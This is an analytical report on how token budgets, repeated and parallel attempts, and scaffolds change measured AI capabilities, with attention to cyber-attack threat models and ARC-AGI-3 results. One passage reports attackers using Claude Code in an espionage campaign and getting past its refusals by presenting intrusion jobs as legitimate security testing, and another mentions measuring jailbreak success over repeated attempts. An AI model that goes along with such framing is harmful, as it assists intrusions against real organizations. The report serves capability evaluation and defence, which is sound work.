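Two of the five curves that McFadyen and colleagues drew for The Last Ones flattened within the tested budget. They think Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve flattened because the model got stuck at steps beyond its ability, and Mythos Preview's because that model had already completed most of the range and had little left to gain. Both cases give a growth rate near zero, so readers also need to see the height of the curve to tell them apart.

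AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute, though a setup error gave the model a head start. A capable enough model can therefore complete an attack on a simulated company for less than AISI's most expensive capture-the-flag runs cost in March.

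### The effect on time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimates time horizons for its narrow cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest.

In May, AISI estimated models' time horizons using a budget of 2.5 million tokens. It knew this was low, but a fixed limit makes models comparable over time, and without one the best models solved too many tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon. In July, it published estimates for larger budgets, using a statistical fit that accounts for runs that hit the limit. For the strongest current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

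If the horizon H grows as a power of the budget B, so that H is proportional to Bᵃ, these two points give the exponent:

a = log(14 / 2) / log(50 / 2.5) = log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65

Doubling the horizon therefore takes about 2.9 times as many tokens. AISI also describes one recent model whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range, which gives an exponent of 0.60.

The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with 2.5 million tokens. With so few failures on long tasks, it is hard to estimate the limit of a model's ability. The exponent would be 0.54 if the true horizon at 50 million tokens were 10 hours, and 0.83 if it were 24 hours.

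### Which way does AISI's power law run?

AISI also found the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each task in a set of 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Tasks that take people longer also took models more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest. So a small budget rules out success on the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that evaluators worry about most.

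AISI calls this relationship a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which most naturally means that tokens grow as human time raised to that power. AISI's own examples don't fit this reading. In them, a minute-long task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Going from a minute to an hour should multiply token use by about 18 to 60 under the power law, but in the examples it multiplies token use by about a thousand.

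The examples fit better if human time grows as *tokens* raised to that power. With an exponent of 0.7, an hour-long task needs about 350 times as many tokens as a minute-long one. If the minute-long task uses 5,000 tokens, the hour-long one uses about 1.7 million, which matches "thousands" and "millions".

The time horizons also favor the reversed reading. A twentyfold budget should multiply the horizon by between 20 and 72 on the natural reading, and by between 8 and 20 on the reversed one. AISI's estimate is 7, just below the reversed range. An exact match is unlikely because one calculation uses the success that took the fewest tokens on each task, while the other requires success 80% of the time.

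The direction greatly affects how many tokens a tester needs to budget. With the exponent of 0.65 from the horizons, a task ten times as long takes about 35 times as many tokens, whereas the natural reading implies at most ten times as many.

### A faster trend at larger budgets

Token budgets also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI's fitted trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons double every 4.7 months at the small budget, as AISI estimated in February for the period since late 2024, a trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months. Over a year, they would grow by a factor of 17 instead of 6.

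These trends rest on few models and, at the top, on the same six long tasks. The time scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's software results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

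If cyber tasks behave like software tasks, this objection doesn't much weaken AISI's jump from 2 to 14 hours, which lies above the flat stretch. It is more of a problem for the trend, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at the small budget was 16 minutes. That is in the middle of the flat stretch, where a modest improvement can lengthen a model's horizon a lot.

### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues split progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

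Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excludes The Last Ones because it is a single task. The researchers estimate by regression that the newest model's reach is about 49 percentage points higher than the oldest model's on capture-the-flag exercises of average difficulty, and 63 points higher on FrontierMath. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

Token efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the capture-the-flag tasks they could solve, and about 40% as many on the 27 tasks that every model could solve. They needed 81% as many on SWE-Bench Pro, and there was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

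Efficiency and reach affect a small-budget test in opposite ways. A more efficient model gets further within the limit, so the test misses less of its capability. A model with more reach can solve long tasks that older models would fail at any budget, but the limit cuts those tasks off, so the test misses more. Reach grew more consistently than efficiency, so a fixed-budget test tends to miss more as models improve. These trends are averages, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

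Analyses differ on whether newer models also gain more from each additional token. In AISI's data, the curves became steeper with each generation on the capture-the-flag suite, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but changed little on the other three benchmarks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. In its data, newer models start with higher scores and keep improving up to larger budgets than older models do. Either pattern would widen the gap between scores at small and large budgets.

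MIRI also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match the stronger model. Larger models gain more per token than smaller ones on long, hard tasks, so extra tokens probably make up least for a weaker model on the tasks that matter most to an attacker.

### Where models can check their work

According to AISI, the gains differ between benchmarks because extra tokens help most when a model has a verifier and can correct its mistakes, as it can when writing exploits. A model giving medical advice has no verifier and may use its remaining tokens to reword the same answer.

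This explanation fits the results at the extremes, hacking and HealthBench, but fits those in between less well. A model can run its code on SWE-Bench Pro, yet more tokens added almost nothing there, perhaps because the usual budget is already large. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools and still gained 11.9 points. Part of that gain came from being able to submit more answers. The gain was 15.5 points when the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues themselves call the explanation only plausible.

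Even where checking is possible, some models benefit much less from it than others. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing analog circuit layouts, GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million.

### Budgets in the billions

The longest published runs come from MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR. The model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and check its own version against some of the tests. On average about a third of the tests stay hidden, so the model can't pass by memorizing the expected outputs. MirrorCode is close to an ideal setting for extra tokens, because the model can check everything it writes.

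Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* notes that many software benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. A $10 limit would have ended the run after 4% of that spending. Even the best versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests, so none counts as solved under MirrorCode's requirement that every test pass.

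The models had probably seen some of these open-source programs in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they seemed to have memorized. It therefore thinks memorization did not dominate the results, though it can't rule out some effect.

Even MirrorCode's limits can cut a run short. According to Epoch AI, its public leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, while the original paper allowed 1 billion tokens on most programs and set no fixed time limit. One of the paper's runs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard would have stopped it after seven days, possibly with most of the token allowance unspent.

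### How long the gains continue

As token budgets grow, performance doesn't keep rising at the same rate. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial coding agents up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program. These problems have no known best answer, so the researchers could track improvement throughout the run instead of waiting for a pass or a fail.

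The researchers measured progress in Elo points, the chess rating system, by comparing the best solution at each budget with the best solutions at other budgets. Their baseline was independent attempts, in which the model starts afresh each time and keeps its best result. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, the first side has a 10/11 chance of producing the best of the eleven, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. Independent attempts therefore gain exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem.

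All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. Several at first beat the yardstick of 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, which means they were building on their earlier work, but all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. Strong human programmers did not slow down like this. On a contest problem where the researchers could compare them, the ten best people overtook the agents within days. METR (2026) also draws the agents' curves as flattening sooner than people's on most current tasks, but notes that this could change.

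For a tester with tokens left to spend, continuing one run eventually yields less than starting again.

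## When do repeated and parallel attempts count as capability?

A success rate over many attempts describes a real capability only if the person in the threat model can recognize a success and can withstand the failures that come before it. If a model writes a hundred exploits and one of them runs, an attacker has a working exploit, because the attacker can try all hundred. If it gives a hundred different answers to a chemistry question and one is right, an amateur gains very little, because the amateur can't tell which one it is. Some attackers can fail 99 times without consequences, but others will get caught.

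### How testers count attempts

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Testers don't know *p*, so they run *n* attempts and count the successes, *c*. The obvious next step is to put c/n into the formula in place of *p*. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the estimator that later studies still use, showed that this consistently gives too low a figure. The formula flattens as *p* rises, so a lucky sample raises the estimate by less than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The paper's own estimator takes all the possible groups of *k* attempts among the *n* on record, and finds the share that contain at least one success:

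pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With two successes in ten attempts, the obvious method gives a pass@5 of 67%, and the corrected one gives 78%.

The estimator needs more than *k* attempts to report a result for *k*. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) concludes that two to four times as many is enough for a stable figure. Rare successes are harder to measure, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that success rates on difficult tasks can be extremely small. If attempts are independent, a model with a 2% chance of success on each has an 82% chance of failing ten in a row, but an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100.

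Two other methods use many attempts but return a single answer. Majority voting takes the answer the model gives most often, while best-of-n takes the answer a verifier scores highest. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) points out that voting fails when many attempts contain similar mistakes. If only 2% of answers are right, voting finds the right one only when the wrong answers are so scattered that no single wrong answer is more common. Pass@k avoids this problem because the tester checks every attempt against an answer key.

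### Recognizing the success

Repeated attempts can produce right answers that are hard to identify without an answer key. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of a set of math problems within 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.44% within 10,000. But when majority voting or a trained scoring model had to pick the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

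Small models still have difficulty selecting the right answer from several attempts. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found that a learned selector closed 29% of the gap between majority voting and pass@16 on one set of hard problems and only 13% on another. Stronger models may choose better. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model that picked the best of several answers seemed to recover much of the lost performance on some benchmarks.

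Many verifiers also make mistakes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes how unit tests and AI judges accept some wrong solutions. Suppose that 2% of a model's attempts are right, and that a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is right with probability 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 29%. Allowing more attempts raises the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, but the probability that the accepted answer is right stays at 29%.

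Running the checker several times helps only if its mistakes are independent. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) took a majority vote of five checks. The vote's balanced accuracy was 77% when the errors were independent and 66% when they had a common cause, compared with 50% for guessing.

A reliable verifier also saves money, because the attacker can stop at the first success. With a 2% chance of success per attempt and a limit of 100 attempts, the attacker makes 43 on average. The savings may be larger with many targets. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) shows that an attacker who has to assign all attempts in advance should spend most of them on targets of medium difficulty and none on the very hardest. An attacker with a verifier can make one attempt at a time, drop each target after a success, and then decide which to try next. A tester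 who gives every task the same number of attempts may therefore underestimate how many targets an attacker can compromise on a fixed budget.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether models solve more tasks when a fixed number of tokens is used in one run or split across several. They compared a single run with ten independent runs that each got a tenth of the budget, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. The scores below are averages over six models at the largest budget for each benchmark.

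| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |

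Ten short runs did better on every benchmark, but the two large gains are on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the model has no tools and can't run anything to check its answers. The 0.606 score counts a question as correct if at least one of ten runs matched the answer key. A person with a real question has no answer key and may be left with several conflicting answers. The pass@10 figures therefore exaggerate the practical help most on these two benchmarks.

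Some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench may also be grading noise. The grader is a language model, and its scores are noisy. McFadyen and colleagues argue in part that the noise cancels out because scores are too high about as often as too low. That works for an average, but pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten runs gets a high enough score, which favors lucky grades. The problem is minor on Humanity's Last Exam, where two stronger judges found only one wrongly accepted answer among 2,186 incorrect ones. That error rate could inflate a ten-run score by at most about half a point.

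On the other three benchmarks, each run needs many tokens before it makes progress, so splitting the token budget across several runs helps only near the top of the tested range. This fits the earlier finding that long runs eventually slow down, which makes restarting worthwhile once each run has had enough tokens to make progress.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting a fixed budget into several shorter runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. The trend is based on only six models, and FrontierMath had only 12 problems, but the results suggest that a tester with a fixed budget should lengthen a new model's attempts before adding more.

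Other studies also find that whether several quick attempts work better than one longer attempt depends on the task. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight quick attempts by one version of a model with a single attempt by a version that reasons at length first. The single attempt scored 1.3 points higher on one programming benchmark, the eight quick attempts scored 1.3 points higher on another, and the scores were nearly equal on a third. When each version had 50 attempts, the reasoning version scored higher on all three, by up to 12 points.

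Making several attempts can be cheaper or more expensive than making one longer attempt. *h1* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, gives a hypothetical example in which an attempt has an 80% chance of finding a proof for $1, a 10% chance of finding one for $100, and a 10% chance of spending $100 and failing. One attempt succeeds 90% of the time at an average cost of $20.80. Two parallel attempts, both stopped at the first proof, succeed 99% of the time and cost $9.92 on average, because a quick success in one usually stops the other before it becomes expensive. In the study's real runs, longer attempts could be cheaper than repeated ones, and the cheaper approach varied by problem.

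Before deciding whether to allow a model fresh attempts, testers can check why it failed. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) included a hint in some runs, at most 25 words long, that sketched a working strategy. A model that succeeds only with the hint has trouble finding an approach, and a fresh attempt may find one. If the model fails even with the hint, restarting is less likely to help.

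### Submitting again after a wrong answer

A model can also try again within a single run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run, with feedback in half the runs. The table shows how many points the models gained between their first submission and the end of the run.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
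| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, models kept finding new right answers for 12 or 13 submissions, while on FrontierMath and HealthBench they made 90% of their gains within three submissions. The researchers had removed the exam's multiple-choice questions, which a model with feedback could have solved by elimination.

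Even the gains without feedback depend on the answer key, because a run got credit if any of its submissions was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models stuck with a correct repair.

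McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where a verifier already exists outside the test, such as running code, checking a formal proof or reading a tool's output. A hacking test that reports success therefore gives the model information an attacker would have anyway. Nobody can provide the same feedback on an open expert question. The 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam show what the models could do when told whether their answers were correct, which is poor evidence of what an amateur could get from them.

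### When failures have a price

The 87% chance of success in 100 attempts assumes that failing costs nothing. Suppose instead that each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of detection, and that detection ends the campaign. The attacker gets another try only after failing unnoticed, which happens with probability 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.931. The chance of success within 100 attempts is then:

0.02 × (1 + 0.931 + 0.931² + … + 0.931⁹⁹) ≈ 0.29

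The campaign lasts between 14 and 15 attempts on average, so most of the planned 100 never happen. The next table shows the campaign's chance of success at other detection rates, with the chance per attempt kept at 2%.

| Chance of detection per failure | Up to 10 attempts | Up to 100 attempts | Up to 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 64% | 67% |
| 5% | 15% | 29% | 29% |
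| 20% | 8% | 9% | 9% |

If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, and detection ends the attack, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 barely improves the attacker's chance of success. Raising the model's success rate per attempt from 2% to 4% increases that chance from 29% to 45%. When failure is risky for the attacker, the success rate on a single attempt is therefore a better measure of the threat than pass@100.

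Allowing retries without penalty is realistic for work that an attacker can do in private. Someone who looks for flaws in a downloaded browser, or takes apart a program to see how it works, can fail thousands of times on their own computer. If the model also runs there, because its weights are public or stolen, its developer doesn't see the attempts either.

Breaking into a live company network is closer to the example with detection, because defenders may notice a failed login or a crashed service. Ordering synthetic DNA from a supplier that screens its customers also carries a risk of detection. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so repeated attempts on them resemble private work more than a real intrusion does. An attacker can narrow this difference by rehearsing on a copy of the target, and a criminal who doesn't care which company they break into can try another after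 losing access to one.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies the pass@k estimator to jailbreaks, measuring the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets a model to comply with a harmful request. When the model is hosted, however, each refused request may lead the developer to close the customer's account. A test that resends prompts without any risk of a ban therefore overstates an attacker's chance of success, unless new accounts are easy to get.

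Time can limit the number of attempts in a laboratory even if nobody is monitoring them. A hundred attempts at a two-week experiment would occupy one bench for almost four years.

### When attempts fail for the same reason

The 87% also assumes that attempts are independent, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists among the critical assumptions of the standard estimator. Attempts at one target often fail together because the model lacks some piece of knowledge or keeps choosing the same wrong approach.

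Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts across many targets. If every target has the same 2% chance per attempt, 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target will succeed at least once 87% of the time. If half the targets are impossible and the rest have a 4% chance, the figure is 49%. If attempts always succeed on one target in fifty and never on the others, it is 2%, however often the attacker tries. The average alone doesn't show which case applies. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) makes the related point that a benchmark's pass@k is an average over tasks, each with its own curve.

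OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering software without its source code, show that models can differ widely in the share of failures they recover with more attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If all the tasks had been equally hard, four independent attempts would have solved 96%, so Sol had little chance of solving most of the tasks it failed. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. Three more attempts recovered about 93% of its failures, compared with 29% for Sol. A tester who ran each task only once would not have learned that Astra could solve almost all the tasks it failed.

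An attacker can make attempts less alike by changing the instructions, the tools or the model. Attempts can also build on each other if each one starts with notes on why the last one failed. The formula for independent attempts then underestimates the chance that at least one succeeds.

### Parallel attempts as a product

Some paid modes now run parallel attempts for the customer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of that model, describes an "ultra" mode that runs four agents by default and uses more tokens to get better and faster results. On SEC-Bench Pro, which requires models to show that flaws in complex software are exploitable, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.2% with one agent and 74.3% in ultra mode. OpenAI also ran this benchmark with 16 agents. On TerminalBench 2.1, ultra mode raised the score from 88.8% to 91.9%.

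Ultra mode came with the Plus plan and higher ones in the coding agent Codex, and with the Pro and Enterprise plans in ChatGPT Work. Programmers could build something similar through a test version of OpenAI's multi-agent interface. In this way, a maximum-resource setting becomes a deployed one. The tester's four-agent scaffold, which used to represent the work of a skilled attacker, now represents what a subscriber can get by changing a setting. The maximum has also risen, since OpenAI's own browser attack with Astra used up to 64 subagents.

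*Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) reports that Google's Deep Think mode, which is open to Google's Ultra subscribers, scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the 14-point difference may come from code execution, which the Deep Think result also used.

Some parallel products divide a task instead of repeating it. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes agent teams in Anthropic's coding tool, where a lead agent splits a job among other agents that research, debug and build at the same time. If four agents each do a quarter of the work, the job may finish sooner, but it still fails if one essential part fails. Pass@4 doesn't apply here, because the team makes only one attempt at the whole task.

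Pass@4 also doesn't measure what a customer gets from a mode that does repeat attempts. The product has to choose one result without an answer key, so its score includes any mistakes in choosing. A pass@4 score can therefore overstate what customers can do when they couldn't have picked out the right answer themselves. To measure what the mode adds for customers, a tester has to switch it on and grade the one result it returns.

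## How much do scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning add?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold and 100% with another. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports those scores and a larger gap for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% with one scaffold and 97.5% with another.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. A model must work out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning, and then win. The score also depends on how many actions the model takes. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and used the median action count of those who finished each level as its baseline. A model that finishes every level but wastes moves scores below 100%, so Astra may have missed some of the 30 points because it was inefficient, not because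 it left games unsolved.

### What differed between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups

The main difference was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard scaffold threw away the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages.

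OpenAI's own scaffold kept Sol's reasoning between actions and used context compaction instead of deleting old messages. With these two changes, Sol raised its score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize now publishes results for two scaffolds. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" preserves the hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for GPT-6.2's predecessor at each level of reasoning effort:

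| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

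Astra did far better with the adapter and its reasoning switched off than in the standard scaffold at maximum effort, and the adapter run cost less. So spending more can't always make up for a poor scaffold. A tester using a poor scaffold can also misjudge how much other settings matter. Going from low to max effort added 45 points in the standard scaffold but less than one point with the adapter.

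With the standard scaffold, Astra's score dipped at low reasoning effort to half of what it was with no reasoning. This may be because a model that can't reason in private puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the standard scaffold keeps.

The model scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold and 100% with the adapter. The adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers get, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex. The standard scaffold gives the model less than a subscriber has, so 70.3% is not the deployed score.

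The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup to OpenAI by saying that a standardized approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. That is sensible for ranking models, although the ranking holds only for that scaffold. Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the standard setup, with 81.2%, well ahead of an OpenAI model that gets everything right with its own memory features. The standard score would be the wrong one for a developer who needs an upper bound on a dangerous ability.

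### What a scaffold gives the model

A scaffold can supply tools as well as memory. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in an outside scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter.

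Other scaffolds build planning and checking into the procedure. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema ("harness" is another word for scaffold). The model first turns the grid of colored cells into objects and variables. It then writes a program that predicts what each action will do, tests the program against its past moves, and uses the program to plan before acting. If a prediction fails, the model revises the program. In effect, the scaffold gives the model a verifier that the benchmark doesn't provide, although this verifier can check only the model's predictions about the game, not its guess about the goal.

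NVIDIA added a supervisor to its agent system, AVO. The main agent chooses what to try, while the supervisor monitors for stagnation or repeated failures and can suggest a different strategy. This helps with a common failure in long runs, where a model uses most of its budget on an approach that won't work.

A scaffold can also use several agents on one problem. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* describes such a system, which Frieder (2026) entered in that year's ARC competition for ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles. Independent agents wrote and tested candidate solutions in separate workspaces, then a "refiner" inspected their work and revised the answers. The refiner can pick out a right answer, which many repeated-attempt tests had no way to do even when the model produced one.

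### Outsiders who beat the developer's score

OpenAI got 38.3% from its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when trying to show it at its best on this benchmark. Schema got 95.35% from the same model on the same public games without changing its weights.

Claude Opus 5 shows a similar jump. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a verified score of 30.16%, a record when the model came out in July. NVIDIA later completed all 183 levels of the public set with Opus 5 and scored 100%. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building agents, reports 99.95%.

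| Model | Scaffold | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize, standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | 95.35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize, standard | 30.16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands Agents | 99.95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA AVO | 100% |

These gaps are not exact measures of how much a scaffold adds. The outside groups reported their own scores. Zeng and colleagues also reran every game on which Sol scored below 80 at maximum effort and kept the higher result, so the test's own scores determined which games got a second attempt and which result counted. NVIDIA warns that its run and ARC Prize's differ in reasoning effort and evaluation setup, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure what AVO contributed.

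Scores also depend on which games are used. With the standard scaffold, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set but only 7.8% on the semi-private one, so the public games may be easier. Anyone can play the public games, so a team can also adjust its scaffold to them, knowingly or not. Under METR's guidelines for elicitation, the tester guards against such tuning by improving the scaffold on a development set and then measuring the result on a separate test set. If the development score is much higher, the tester has probably tuned the scaffold to particular tasks.

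Still, tuning alone can't easily explain a jump from 30% to 100% that several quite different designs produced. One of them, VISTA, is an interface that runs Opus 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool. According to NVIDIA, it also completed all 183 levels, using 7,542 actions. AVO, NVIDIA's specialized agent system, used 6,624, about 12% fewer. The small difference suggests that a competent programmer could already have achieved most of the improvement.

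The ARC competition adds evidence from much smaller budgets. Frieder's system used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, compressed to run on a single professional graphics card. It had nine hours and no internet access, and scored 75.56 on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. That is above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, although the two tests may not use the same games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design, inference and training, and finds no single component that explains it. Evaluators could add a single technique to their scaffold, but they can hardly reproduce dozens of small improvements for every dangerous ability they test.

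### Attackers build scaffolds too

There is direct evidence that attackers build scaffolds too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations and had broken into a small number of them. The group built a system around the tool that divided an intrusion into smaller jobs, gave them to Claude along with ordinary security software, and passed the results to the next stage. People made the main decisions, and the model did most of the work between them.

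The attackers had only the commercial product, not a helpful-only variant, and got past the model's refusals by presenting the jobs as legitimate security testing. Even with the scaffold, the model was unreliable at hacking and sometimes reported login details that didn't work.

Defenders have built similar systems. Goemans, Altman and colleagues point to Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. They describe it as the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Several outside groups have since built their own vulnerability-finding systems. Goemans, Altman and colleagues also say that most products built on AI models do not push the limits of capability. A tester therefore needs to survey only the few scaffolds that are good at the dangerous task, though it may not be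 obvious in advance which those are.

### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

People were trying to measure this well before the current models. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results on tools, prompting, scaffolds, methods for choosing among answers, and fine-tuning data. To compare them, they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". If P(C) is the performance of a model trained with computation C, and an enhancement lifts that model's performance to P*, then:

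compute-equivalent gain = C* / C, where P(C*) = P*

If a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without it would take five times the training computation, the scaffold's gain is 5. Most of the enhancements in the review had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

That unit of measurement doesn't work well for the newest results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 95% with Schema, while the best standard score that Faisal reports for any model, months later, is 81.2%. Even allowing for the easier public games, there may be no model yet whose extra training raises the standard score as much as Schema raised Sol's, so we can say only that the gain is larger than the range covered by existing models' standard scores.

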